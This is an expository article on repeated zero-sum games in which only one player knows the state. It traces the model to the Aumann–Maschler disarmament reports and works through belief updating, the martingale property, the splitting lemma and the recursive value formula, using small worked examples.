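# Belief as the state variable: how an informed player chooses moves in a repeated zero-sum game with incomplete information

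## The game, and the informed player's problem

A repeated zero-sum game with incomplete information is a mathematical model in which two players play the same game many times, one player's gain is the other's loss, and one player knows something about which game they are playing that the other does not. *Asymmetric information games and cyber security* (Jones, 2013) applies models of this kind to the attacker and defender of a computer system. Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* mentions firms that do not know each other's costs and traders who bargain over an asset of uncertain worth. In each case, the better-informed side gains now by acting on what it knows, but the other side can learn from those actions and use what it learns from then on.

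The model came out of work on the Geneva disarmament talks that Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm, began in 1964 for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its team included the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler and, a little later, Richard Stearns. Aumann recalled in Hart's *An interview with Robert Aumann* (2006) that he and Maschler were struck that the talks were repeated while neither side knew how many weapons the other held. An American proposal might therefore change what the Soviet side believed about the American arsenal, and so what it did in later rounds. The three wrote up their theory in reports to the agency between 1966 and 1968, which circulated for years as bootleg copies. Sorin recalls in *Reviews and Comments* that in 1978 he knew the reports only as mysterious codes in another paper's references. MIT Press published them in 1995 as Aumann and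 Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

### The model

The basic version, with which Aumann and Maschler's book begins, is much simpler than a disarmament conference because only one player has a secret and the two have no interests in common. Sorin and Zamir (2015), in *Full Information on One Side*, call it the simplest class of these games.

There is a finite list of possible *states*, and each state *k* has its own payoff matrix *M^k*. When the row player chooses row *a* and the column player chooses column *b* in state *k*, the column player pays the row player *M^k*(*a*, *b*). Before play starts, chance draws one state according to probabilities *p*, the *prior*, and that state stays the same throughout the game. Both players know the prior and all the matrices, but only the row player learns the state. The row player is therefore called the *informed player*, and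 the column player the *uninformed player*.

At each stage, the informed player chooses a row and the uninformed player simultaneously chooses a column. Both then see the two moves, and the next stage uses the same matrix. The informed player tries to maximize the payoffs, and the uninformed player tries to minimize them.

The players are not told their payoffs. The informed player can work out each payoff from the state and both moves, but the uninformed player cannot, because they don't know the state. In many games, seeing a single payoff would reveal it to them. Hiding the payoffs is realistic in some settings. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) gives the example of an attacker jamming a wireless sensor network, who may see which channel the network uses but be unable to measure how much data gets through. In the disarmament problem,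 neither side could tell what an agreement was worth to it without knowing the other's arsenal and capacity to build more.

### Strategies, guarantees and value

A player can pick a move at random using a *mixed move*, which assigns a probability to each available move, such as 1/2 to Top and 1/2 to Bottom. Players mix because they choose simultaneously, and an opponent who can predict a move can often prepare the most damaging reply. Mixed moves make the payoff random, so game theorists work with its average, the expected payoff.

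A *strategy* specifies a mixed move for every stage and every *history* (the list of moves both players have made so far). The informed player's strategy can also depend on the state, so it contains a separate plan for each state, while the uninformed player's strategy can depend only on the history.

A strategy of the informed player *guarantees* an amount if the expected payoff is at least that large whatever the opponent does. The highest amount that any strategy guarantees is the informed player's *security level*, and a strategy that achieves it is a *security strategy*. In symbols, if γ(σ, τ) is the expected payoff when the informed player uses σ and the uninformed player uses τ, the security level is

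max over σ of the min over τ of γ(σ, τ).

The uninformed player wants the payoff small, so their security level is instead the min over τ of the max over σ, the smallest upper bound on the payoff that some τ can guarantee against every σ. When the game has finitely many states, moves and stages, the minimax theorem implies that the two players' security levels are equal. This common level is the *value* of the game. Renault describes it as the fair price for the row player to pay for the right to play.

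A guarantee is a cautious standard because it must hold even against an opponent who knows everything except the state and the outcomes of the random draws, including the probability that the informed player's strategy gives each move in each state. Another strategy might do better against a careless opponent, but its success would depend on that carelessness.

### Three games

Three small games, adapted from standard examples, show how the effects of secret knowledge can differ. Each has two equally likely states, α and β, and the informed player chooses between Top and Bottom. In Games A and B the uninformed player chooses between Left and Right; Game C adds a Middle column. The table lists the informed player's payoffs in column order, from left to right.

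| Game | Informed player's move | Payoffs in state α | Payoffs in state β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A | Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | Top | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| C | Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| C | Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

In Game A the informed player can earn a positive payoff only at Top-Left in state α and only at Bottom-Right in state β. The obvious greedy strategy, Top in α and Bottom in β, earns 1/2 on average at the first stage and 0 at every later stage. The first-stage average is 1/2 whichever column the opponent picks, because each state has probability 1/2 and Left yields 1 in α while Right yields 1 in β. After that stage, the row reveals the state to an opponent who knows the strategy, who then plays Right forever after Top and Left forever after Bottom.

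The informed player can instead ignore the state and toss a fair coin between Top and Bottom at every stage. If the opponent plays Left, the payoff is 1 only when the state is α and the coin picks Top, which happens with probability 1/4. The expected payoff is therefore 1/4, and it is the same if the opponent plays Right. This is half of what the greedy move earns at the first stage, but the informed player keeps earning it because the opponent learns nothing about the state from the moves.

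Which course is better depends on how the stage payoffs are added up, and the literature uses three methods. The *n-stage game* has a fixed length, and its value, written *v_n*, is measured as an average payoff per stage. Greedy play in Game A averages 1/(2*n*), against 1/4 for the coin, so it is better with one stage, equal with two and worse with three or more. In the *discounted game*, play never ends but later stages count for less. Stage *t* has weight λ(1 − λ)^(*t*−1), where λ is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Greedy play is worth λ/2, so it beats the coin only if λ is above 1/2, when the first stage counts for more than all the later ones together.

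The third method, for the *infinitely repeated game*, demands more of a strategy. The informed player guarantees an amount *w* in this game if, for any small margin ε, a single strategy secures an average of at least *w* − ε in every game beyond some length. In *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*, Laraki and Sorin justify this requirement by noting that a player may need to know a long game's exact duration to play well, even when its value is clear. Game A has a simple strategy that depends on the duration. The informed player tosses the coin for *n* − 1 stages and makes the greedy move at the last one, when the opponent has no later stage in which to punish it. This raises the average to 1/4 + 1/(4*n*). Over ten stages the total is 2.75, compared with 2.5 for the coin alone and 0.5 for greed at the outset. A player who does not know which stage is the last cannot use this strategy. As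 the game grows longer, the gain in the average shrinks to zero, and 1/4 per stage is the most that the informed player can guarantee in the long run.

*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes the informed player's problem as a choice between taking short-run gains that risk revealing the information and concealing it to gain more later. Aumann summarized the problem in his interview with Hart by saying that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

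But revealing the state can be harmless. Game B is Game A with losses in place of gains. The informed player plays Bottom in α and Top in β and never loses anything. The opponent learns the state after one stage but has no column that can exploit it. Hiding the state would be a mistake, since an informed player who ignored it could not keep the expected loss below 1/4 per stage.

Game C is harder. Playing Top in α and Bottom in β earns the informed player 2 at the first stage against any column, but it reveals the state. The opponent then plays Middle in α or Left in β, and the informed player gets 0 from then on. If the informed player ignores the state, the opponent plays Right at every stage, and the payoff is again 0 because the 2 and the −2 cancel across the two states. Renault shows that the informed player can still guarantee an average of 1 with a strategy that reveals the state only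 in part.

### The trouble with histories

An informed player who wants to reveal only part of what they know has to keep track of how much they have already revealed. The complete record is the history of moves, and a strategy as defined above must specify a mixed move for each state after every possible history. In Games A and B, each stage adds one of four pairs of moves, so there are four possible histories before stage 2, sixteen before stage 3, and 4^19, about 275 billion, before stage 20. Earlier work that Li and Shamma build on showed that each player has a security strategy that ignores the uninformed player's past moves, because those moves reveal nothing about the state beyond what the informed player's own moves reveal. This leaves 2^19 histories before stage 20, a little over half a million, but the number still doubles with each further stage. Because such strategies soon take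 too much memory to store, *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) uses strategies that depend on a sufficient statistic instead.

The term comes from statistics, where a statistic is any quantity calculated from a set of observations. The lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) reproduce R. A. Fisher's 1922 definition, under which a statistic is *sufficient* for an unknown quantity when nothing else calculated from the same observations adds any information about that quantity. Suppose a casino inspector has an ordered log of ten thousand roulette spins and wants to know whether the wheel favours some numbers (another set of notes, *Sufficiency*, has a similar example). If the spins are independent and the wheel does not change, the inspector can count how often each number came up and throw the log away, since the order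 of the spins has no bearing on the wheel's bias. If the wheel was working loose during the night, the order would matter and the counts would not be enough. Whether a summary is sufficient therefore depends on the model of how the observations came about.

A summary of a game's history can replace the full history if it lets a player choose moves equally well. The informed player already knows the state, but needs to track how much the opponent could have worked out from the history. The opponent's *belief* measures this. It is the probability of each state given the informed player's past moves and strategy, calculated from the prior by Bayes's rule. With two states, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, however long the game has lasted. In Game A, ten stages of coin tossing can produce 1,048,576 different histories, and the belief is 1/2 after every one of them. In the *n*-stage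 game, the informed player has a security strategy that depends only on the state, the belief and the stage number. In the discounted game, the state and the belief are enough, because the future looks the same from every stage.

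## Updating the belief: the uninformed player modelled as a Bayesian

The informed player can update the belief after every move with a short calculation. It needs the belief before the move and the probability with which the informed player's strategy makes that move in each state. Write *p^k* for the current probability of state *k*, and *x^k*(*s*) for the probability that the strategy plays move *s* when the state is *k*. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the state is *k* and the move is *s*. Adding these products over all the states gives *P*(*s*), the total probability of move *s*. Bayes's rule divides each product by the total:

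new probability of *k* after move *s* = *p^k* *x^k*(*s*) / *P*(*s*).

Suppose that in Game A the informed player plays Top with probability 3/4 in state α and 1/4 in state β, and so usually, but not always, makes the greedy move. If the first move is Top, the uninformed player updates the belief as follows.

| Step | State α | State β | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the move | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
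| Probability of Top in this state | 3/4 | 1/4 | |
| Product of the two | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Product divided by the total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Bottom lowers the probability of α to 1/4. If the informed player keeps the same mixture at the second stage, a second Top raises the belief in α from 3/4 to 9/10, while a Bottom after a Top brings it back to 1/2. Odds are quicker to use for longer runs. Each Top multiplies the odds of α against β by 3 (3/4 divided by 1/4), and each Bottom divides them by 3. Seven Tops and three Bottoms, in any order, make the odds 81 to 1.

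Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, compute the belief all at once. They multiply the prior probability of each state by the probabilities of all the past moves in that state, then divide by the total over all states. Updating after each move gives the same answer, because the intermediate totals cancel, but it is safer on a computer. Without the intermediate divisions, the product becomes too small for an ordinary floating-point number to hold after a little over a thousand moves of probability 1/2 each.

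The formula does not include the uninformed player's columns. That player chooses without knowing the state, so after any given history each column is equally likely in α and β, and its factor cancels. As Renault notes, the belief therefore depends on neither the uninformed player's strategy nor their latest move.

### The Bayesian opponent as a worst case

The belief is what an opponent would think if they knew the informed player's strategy and applied Bayes's rule without error. Few real opponents meet either condition, but the informed player assumes such an opponent because no other opponent who has seen the same moves can reduce the informed player's expected payoff further.

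To see why, fix a strategy for the informed player that takes no account of the uninformed player's past moves. Some security strategy always has this form, so nothing is lost by the restriction. Suppose that the belief is *p* and the uninformed player picks column *b*. The expected payoff of the stage is

*r*(*p*, *b*) = the sum, over all states *k* and rows *a*, of *p^k* *x^k*(*a*) *M^k*(*a*, *b*).

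The uninformed player's choice of column affects only the current stage's payoff. Chance fixed the state before play began, the update formula contains only the informed player's probabilities, and the informed player's later moves do not react to the column. The uninformed player's best reply is therefore to pick, at every stage, the column with the smallest *r*(*p*, *b*) at the current belief. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (Bressaud and Quas, 2014) uses this argument for a version of Game A in which the state may change between stages. The argument still holds there because the uninformed player's moves do not influence the changes.

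Any other opponent might choose columns out of habit, at random, or on a mistaken theory of what the informed player is doing, but the true probability of each state, given the moves so far, is still *p*. The expected payoff of the stage is therefore *r*(*p*, *b*) for the column they pick, or an average of such values if they pick at random, so it is at least the smallest *r*(*p*, *b*). Since this holds after every history, it also holds for the sum over all the stages. The payoff against the Bayesian is therefore exactly what the strategy guarantees.

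When the informed player uses the mixture from the table at both stages of Game A, the total payoff depends on how well the opponent updates the belief. The first stage earns 3/8 against either column. After a Top, the belief in α is 3/4, and the second stage earns 9/16 against Left but only 3/16 against Right. After a Bottom, these two figures are swapped. A Bayesian opponent therefore plays Right after Top and Left after Bottom, which limits the total to 3/8 + 3/16 = 9/16, all the informed player can count on. The total rises to 3/4 against an opponent who plays Left at both stages, and to 15/16 against one who reads the signal backwards, playing Left after Top and Right after Bottom.

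Some strategies earn the informed player the same amount however well the opponent plays. If the informed player in Game A chooses the mixture so that "α and Top" is exactly as likely as "β and Bottom", the opponent's expected loss is the same for Left and Right. Bressaud and Quas call a strategy with this property at every stage indifferent from the uninformed player's point of view, and show that every reply to it is a best reply. Tossing a fair coin at belief 1/2 is an example. At belief 3/4, the informed player can do this without using the state, by playing Top with probability 1/4, which earns 3/16. Playing Top with probability 1/3 in α and never in β also works and earns 1/4, but playing Top then reveals that the state is α.

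An opponent might also base their play on their own past moves, for instance by acting differently after playing Left twice. Li and Shamma prove that this gains nothing if the informed player ignores those moves. In that case, averaging over the past moves turns any reply that depends on them into one that does not and has the same expected payoff.

The informed player could even publish the strategy in advance without lowering the guarantee. More information never weakens an opponent in a zero-sum game. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) makes the same point about communication before play, which can only help the uninformed player hold the payoff down. The guarantee does not cover information about the state that the uninformed player gets from another source, such as seeing a payoff.

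Current algorithms assume the same kind of opponent. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) covers partially observable stochastic games, in which both players may have private information. At each step, it values a player's policy by what the policy guarantees against an opponent who plays a best response. In *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026) study games of continuous motion, such as a drone landing under attack, in which one side knows the true objective and the other has only a probability for each possible one. Their uninformed side also plays a best response to the informed side's strategy, and they update the belief with the formula above.

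The uninformed player usually cannot compute this belief, since that would require knowing the informed player's strategy.

### The belief is a martingale

The belief is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Move *s* occurs with probability *P*(*s*) and changes the probability of state *k* from *p^k* to *p^k* *x^k*(*s*) / *P*(*s*). Multiplying this new probability by *P*(*s*) gives *p^k* *x^k*(*s*). Adding over all the moves gives *p^k*, because the probabilities *x^k*(*s*) of the different moves in state *k* add up to 1.

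In the worked example, the belief in α goes from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, so the average stays at 1/2. At the next stage, starting from 3/4, Top has probability 5/8 and moves the belief to 9/10, while Bottom has probability 3/8 and moves it to 1/2. The average is again unchanged, at 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4.

These averages are taken over both the state and the move, from the viewpoint of someone who does not know the state. The informed player knows the state and should expect the belief in it to rise. If the state is α, Top comes up with probability 3/4, so the expected belief in α after one move is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. If the state is β, the expected belief in α is 3/8. More generally, when *k* is the true state, its expected new probability is 1/*p^k* times the average of the square of its new probability, where that average is taken without knowing the state. The average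 of a square is at least the square of the average, which here is (*p^k*)², so the expected new probability is at least *p^k*.

The martingale property thus limits how far the informed player can mislead an opponent who knows the strategy. Ghimire and colleagues write that the informed player may even manipulate the other side's belief, and in a single play this is possible. In state β of the example, the informed player plays Top with probability 1/4, and when they do, the belief in α rises to 3/4 although α is false. But the more often they bluff this way, the less Top raises the belief in α. If they played Top with probability 3/4 in β as well, seeing Top would not change the belief at all.

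The property also limits how much the belief can move in total. Renault shows that the expected sum of the squared changes in the probability of state *k*, over any number of stages, is at most *p^k*(1 − *p^k*), where *p^k* is the prior. Because the average change is zero, each stage raises the expected square of the belief by exactly the expected squared change. Over all the stages, these increases add up to the expected square of the last belief minus the square of the prior. A probability is never smaller than its own square, so the expected square of the last belief is at most the expected last belief, which is the prior. The sum is therefore at most *p^k* − (*p^k*)².

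With a prior of 1/2, the limit is 1/4. The greedy strategy in Game A uses all of it in one move, because the belief jumps up or down by 1/2. The milder mixture changes the belief by 1/4 at the first stage, which uses 1/16 and leaves 3/16 for the rest of the game, however long it lasts.

Because the limit does not grow with the number of stages, the belief must eventually settle, even if the informed player goes on mixing differently in the two states forever. Castellon Koltun and colleagues use this to extend the worst-case argument to games in which the payoff is not a sum of stage payoffs, such as that of an investor who cares about both average profit and how much it fluctuates. The opponent cannot minimize such a payoff stage by stage, so they construct one who divides the game into blocks of stages. At the start of each block, this opponent adopts a strategy that would be nearly the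 best for the current belief if the informed player ignored the state. The opponent keeps to that strategy until the belief has moved a set distance, then starts a new block. Since the belief settles, the opponent changes strategy only finitely many times, and over the last block the informed player's moves hardly depend on the state. The method works for payoffs that depend only on long-run behaviour, meaning that changing finitely many moves does not affect them.

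### Splitting a belief

Bayes's rule determines the uninformed player's beliefs from the informed player's mixture. When choosing a strategy, it is often easier for the informed player to choose the beliefs first and then find a mixture that produces them. The *splitting lemma*, which Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, credits to Aumann and Maschler, gives the exact conditions under which such a mixture exists.

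Suppose that the informed player wants the belief to become *q_s* after signal *s*, and wants each signal to have total probability *w_s*, where the *w_s* are positive and add up to 1. The lemma states that they can arrange this whenever the average of the target beliefs, weighted by the *w_s*, is the present belief *p*. In state *k*, they should send signal *s* with probability

*x^k*(*s*) = *w_s* *q_s^k* / *p^k*.

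To prove it, we first check that the *x^k*(*s*) are probabilities. In state *k* they add up to the weighted average of the *q_s^k*, which is *p^k*, divided by *p^k*, so the total is 1. The probability that the state is *k* and the signal is *s* is *p^k* *x^k*(*s*) = *w_s* *q_s^k*. Adding over the states gives *w_s*, the intended total probability of the signal, because the entries of *q_s* add up to 1. Dividing *w_s* *q_s^k* by *w_s* leaves *q_s^k*, the intended belief. If *p^k* is 0, the formula is undefined, but state *k* then never occurs and the informed player can plan anything for it.

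If the belief is 1/2 and the targets are 3/4 and 1/4, each with weight 1/2, the signal that leads to 3/4 must have probability (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4 in α and (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2) = 1/4 in β. Using Top as this signal and Bottom as the other gives the mixture in the first table.

The targets need not be symmetric. Suppose the informed player wants the belief in α to end at 1 or at 1/4. The weights must then be 1/3 and 2/3, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. By the formula, the first signal occurs with probability 2/3 in α and never in β, and the second occurs with probability 1/3 in α and always in β. The two outcomes cannot be equally likely, because the average belief would then be 5/8 instead of 1/2. According to *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020), which is mainly about several observers with different signals, the condition on the average is both necessary and sufficient when there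 is only one observer.

In Game C, Renault uses the split into 3/4 and 1/4. Before the first stage, the informed player draws one of the two rows, giving Top probability 3/4 in α and 1/4 in β, and then plays that row at every stage. If the row is Top, the belief in α is 3/4. Left then gives the informed player 4 × 3/4 = 3 per stage on average, Middle gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, and Right gives 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1. If the row is Bottom, the payoffs are the same with Left and Middle exchanged. The informed player thus gets at least 1 per stage on average. The belief doesn't change after the first stage, because the opponent then expects the same row again in either state.

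Here the row itself is the signal, but the informed player may want more target beliefs than there are rows, or the row that would make a good signal may have a low payoff. Tomala argues that neither matters. Suppose the informed player could send a message before play starts. They could split the belief as the lemma describes and, after each message, play a strategy that does well at the resulting belief. This would guarantee them the weighted average of what they can guarantee at the target beliefs. Hiding the message from the opponent cannot lower the guarantee, because it only removes the opponent's strategies that depend on the message. A hidden message is just a private random draw, which the rules already allow. So in the original game the informed player can make the draw in secret, follow the corresponding strategy, and guarantee at least the same average.

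Ghimire and colleagues build their software around this change of variables. An outer calculation chooses how the belief should split at each point in time, and an inner one finds the best movements for the resulting beliefs. In one game, one side tries to reach a target that only it knows. With ten time steps, the program solved this game about ten times a second.

### Mistakes in using the belief

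When the total probability of a move is zero, the formula divides zero by zero. Renault assigns such histories an arbitrary belief, and Castellon Koltun and colleagues leave the belief undefined. Neither choice affects the guarantee, because a history that the strategy never produces has no weight in the expected payoff. The choice matters only if the informed player makes a slip. Suppose that in Game C they have been playing Top and play Bottom by accident at the fifth stage. If the accident was equally likely in α and β, it is not evidence for either state, and it is sensible to keep the old belief of 3/4 and go back to Top. If they are more likely to slip in one state, the slip reveals information about the state, and the guarantee does not cover the loss.

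The formula still works when a move has probability zero in only one of the states, but the move permanently reduces that state's probability to zero, because later updates only multiply that zero. After the greedy Top in Game A, no later move can make β possible again for an opponent who knows the strategy. Even a small chance of Top in β avoids this. If the informed player plays Top with probability 1 in α and 1/100 in β, β still has probability 1/101 after a Top.

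A more common mistake is to update on the move that was played and ignore the mixture that produced it. How much a move reveals depends on its probability in every state, not only the true one. An informed player who plays Top in state α may think they have revealed the state, because Top is the move that profits from α. But if they would have played Top with the same probability in β, they have revealed nothing. The informed player therefore has to choose a mixture for every state, including those they know to be false, before they can calculate the uninformed player's belief.

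They also have to play the row that the first draw gives. Suppose the plan is again 3/4 and 1/4, but the informed player draws a second time whenever the first draw gives the less profitable row. The true probability of Top is then 15/16 in α and 1/16 in β, and the belief in α after Top is 15/16. A player who still calculates with 3/4 thinks their secret is much safer than it is, and any guarantee based on that number is wrong.

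The last difficulty is that the guarantee is only an average over the states, weighted by the prior, because Li and Shamma, like the rest of this literature, define the payoff as an expected value that includes the draw of the state. A strategy that guarantees 1/4 per stage may therefore earn much less in one of the states. If the informed player tosses a fair coin at every stage of Game A and the opponent always plays Right, the payoff per stage is 0 in α and 1/2 in β. No strategy could do better in α against this opponent, because the Right column there contains only zeros. The average also depends on the prior being correct. If α really had probability 9/10, the same strategy would earn only 1/20 per stage against the same opponent.

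An informed player who knows that the state is α gains nothing by departing from a security strategy, even though it was designed for the average over states, as long as the opponent also plays a security strategy. The overall expected payoff is a weighted sum with one term for each state, and the plan for α affects only the term for α. A plan that is a best reply overall must therefore be a best reply in each state that has positive probability. In the two-stage version of Game A, for instance, the informed player's security strategy is to choose the first row by a coin toss and then make the greedy move. The opponent has a security strategy that mixes the columns equally at first and then plays Right with probability 3/4 after Top and 1/4 after Bottom. In state α, starting with Top earns 1/2 + 1/4 and starting with Bottom earns 0 + 3/4. Both total 3/4, so tossing the coin does as well as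 always starting with Top.

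## Why the belief can replace the history

The informed player can use the updating rule to work out what each mixture would reveal. To choose among mixtures, they also need to know the value of the rest of the game at each belief. Aumann and Maschler gave a recursive formula that expresses the value of a game with *n* + 1 stages in terms of the value of a game with *n* stages. The informed player can solve it by starting from the last stage and working back.

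### The recursive formula

Suppose *n* + 1 stages remain, the belief is *p*, and the informed player is considering a mixture *x* that plays each row *s* with probability *x^k*(*s*) in state *k*.

If the opponent picks column *b*, the expected payoff of the current stage is *r*(*p*, *b*), as defined in the last section. The opponent can hold it down to the minimum of *r*(*p*, *b*) over all columns *b*.

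Row *s* then comes up with total probability *P*(*s*), and if it does, the belief becomes *p_s*. There are *n* stages left, the state and the matrices have not changed, and both players have seen the same moves. They are therefore in the same position as at the start of an *n*-stage game in which chance draws the state with probabilities *p_s*. That game is worth *v_n*(*p_s*) per stage, or *n* *v_n*(*p_s*) in total.

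The opponent's present column has no effect on this second amount, because neither *P*(*s*) nor *p_s* contains it. The informed player adds the two parts and picks the best mixture:

(*n* + 1) *v*_{*n*+1}(*p*) = max over *x* of [ min over *b* of *r*(*p*, *b*) + *n* × (sum over *s* of *P*(*s*) *v_n*(*p_s*)) ].

With one stage left there is no future, so *v*_1(*p*) is the largest value of the formula's first part alone. The formula then gives *v*_2 from *v*_1, *v*_3 from *v*_2, and so on. Laraki and Sorin trace the formula to Aumann and Maschler's reports of 1966 and 1967.

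### What each player can guarantee

The formula is plausible, but a proof has to show that the informed player can guarantee the right-hand side and that the uninformed player can prevent them from getting more.

For their half of the proof, the informed player uses the maximizing mixture now and, after row *s*, a security strategy for the *n*-stage game with prior *p_s*. They earn at least the smallest *r*(*p*, *b*) in the present stage. The opponent's later play is a strategy in that *n*-stage game, even if it depends on the first column, so the informed player earns at least *n* *v_n*(*p_s*) over the remaining stages. This half does not need the minimax theorem if *v_n* is defined as the informed player's security level.

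For the other half, suppose the opponent knows the informed player's strategy, whatever it is. The opponent picks the column with the smallest *r*(*p*, *b*). After row *s*, the opponent faces the rest of the strategy in an *n*-stage game with prior *p_s*. No strategy guarantees more than *n* *v_n*(*p_s*) in that game, so some reply holds the payoff to at most that amount. The total is then at most the bracket in the formula, evaluated at the strategy's first mixture, which is at most the maximum.

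This argument only gives the opponent a separate reply to each strategy. The opponent doesn't know which strategy they face, so to guarantee an upper bound they need one that works against all of them. Getting one requires the minimax theorem. In a finite game, if every strategy of one player has a reply that holds the payoff to some amount, then the other player has a single strategy that holds it to that amount against all of them.

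Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, give a more symmetrical proof, which also covers games in which each player has a secret. They first let the second player reply to the first, as above, and conclude that the value is at most the max-min of the one-stage problem. They then swap the players' roles and conclude that the value is at least the min-max. Since a max-min is never larger than the corresponding min-max, all three numbers are equal. Both halves of the proof use the minimax theorem, because each treats the value as a different player's security level. The proof also shows that the max and the min in the formula can be swapped.

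However, Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton note that when both players have secrets, neither can use the formula to choose moves, because each would need the other's strategy to update the beliefs. When only one player has a secret, that player's own strategy determines the belief completely, and the formula can be used to construct a security strategy. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008) proves a similar formula for a wider class of games with an informed player, also by working back from the last stage that counts.

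### The discounted game

Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton allow the stages to have any weights that add up to 1. If the first stage has weight θ, the bracket becomes θ times the present payoff plus 1 − θ times the expected value of the remaining game, with its weights rescaled to add up to 1. In a game with *n* equally weighted stages, θ = 1/*n* and the remaining game has *n* − 1 stages.

In the discounted game, θ is λ, and the later stages have weights λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Scaling up means dividing by 1 − λ, which gives back the original weights. The remaining game is the same game with a new prior, so the same function appears on both sides:

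*v*_λ(*p*) = max over *x* of [ λ × min over *b* of *r*(*p*, *b*) + (1 − λ) × (sum over *s* of *P*(*s*) *v*_λ(*p_s*)) ].

The minimax theorem for finite games does not apply directly here, because the game never ends. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton cut the game off at a late stage. If λ is 1/10, for example, the stages after the 66th together have less than a thousandth of the total weight. The shortened game is finite, so it has a value. Restoring the missing stages changes each player's security level by at most a thousandth of the largest payoff, so the two levels differ by at most two thousandths of it. Cutting the game off later makes this bound as small as one likes, so the two levels must be equal.

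The discounted formula has no last stage to start from, but it still determines *v*_λ. If two functions differ by at most *d* at every belief, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most (1 − λ)*d*, because the functions enter only as averages multiplied by 1 − λ. The right-hand side leaves a solution unchanged, so any two solutions must be equal. For the same reason, a player can start from any guess, apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and approach the true value.

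Lloyd Shapley wrote the first equation of this kind in 1953, when he solved *stochastic games*, in which the current state changes but both players always know it. Sorin (2010), in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, identifies two ingredients of Shapley's equation, a state known to both sides and a division of the weight between the current stage and later ones. In Aumann and Maschler's formula, the belief takes the place of the known state. Laraki and Sorin warn that the likeness is exact only for the value. In the stochastic game with the belief as its state, the players are assumed to announce their mixtures, which they do not do in the real game.

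### What the informed player has to remember

For each number of remaining stages and each belief, the informed player picks a mixture that reaches the maximum in the formula. At each stage they look up the mixture for the current belief, draw a row from the part for the true state, and update the belief. Applying the informed player's half of the proof at every stage shows that this plan guarantees the value of the game.

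The informed player has a security strategy that depends only on the state, the belief and, in the *n*-stage game, the stage number. The player's own past moves affect this strategy only through the belief, and the opponent's past moves do not affect it.

The discounted game has no last stage from which to start the argument, so we compare values directly. Let *g*(*p*) be what the plan guarantees at belief *p*. Both *g* and *v*_λ satisfy the discounted equation with the plan's mixtures in place of the maximum. The argument used to compare two solutions then shows that the largest gap between *g* and *v*_λ is at most 1 − λ times itself, so the gap is zero.

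Coulomb's *Games with a Recursive Structure*, based on a lecture by Jean-François Mertens, reaches a similar conclusion for games in which both players receive signals. It shows that a strategy based on beliefs guarantees as much in the game with the original signals as in a game where the players receive only the beliefs those signals lead to. The opponent may react to details that the beliefs leave out, but averaging the opponent's play over all signals that lead to the same belief leaves the payoff unchanged. The proof relies on the game being zero-sum.

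A belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so the informed player cannot list a mixture for every belief in advance. They can instead compute the mixtures for the beliefs that arise, usually with linear programs.

### Game A by hand

In Game A, the payoff is 1 for Top against Left in state α and for Bottom against Right in state β, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the belief in α, *x* the probability of playing Top in α, and *y* the probability of playing Bottom in β, so *x* and *y* are the probabilities of the greedy move in each state.

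With one stage left, Left costs the opponent *px* and Right costs (1 − *p*)*y*. The informed player wants the smaller of the two to be as large as possible, and greedy play, *x* = *y* = 1, makes both as large as they can be. Hence

*v*_1(*p*) = the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.

With two stages left, the informed player also has to count the value of the last stage. After Top, that stage is worth the smaller of the two states' probabilities. Multiplying by the probability of Top turns this into the smaller of the probabilities of "α and Top" and "β and Top", which are *px* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *y*). The same holds for Bottom. At *p* = 1/2 every term has a factor of 1/2, and the total over the two stages is

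1/2 × [ min(*x*, *y*) + min(*x*, 1 − *y*) + min(1 − *x*, *y*) ].

The first term is the present payoff, and the other two come from the last stage, after Top and after Bottom. To find the maximum, suppose that *x* is at most *y*; the other case is symmetric. The first term is then *x*. The other two are at most 1 − *y* and *y*, so the bracket is at most 1 + *x*. They are also at most 1 − *y* and 1 − *x*, so the bracket is at most 2 − *y*. The bracket is therefore at most the average of these two bounds, (3 + *x* − *y*)/2, which is at most 3/2 because *x* ≤ *y*.

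The bracket equals 3/2 only when *x* and *y* are both 1/2, so the best total is 3/4 and *v*_2(1/2) = 3/8. The informed player reaches this total only by tossing a fair coin at the first stage, which reveals nothing, and then making the greedy move. The table compares the coin with two first-stage mixtures that do reveal something.

| Probability of the greedy move at stage 1 | Payoff at stage 1 | Belief in α after Top | Value of stage 2 | Total |
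|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Raising the probability of the greedy move by 0.01 gains 0.005 at the first stage and loses 0.01 at the second.

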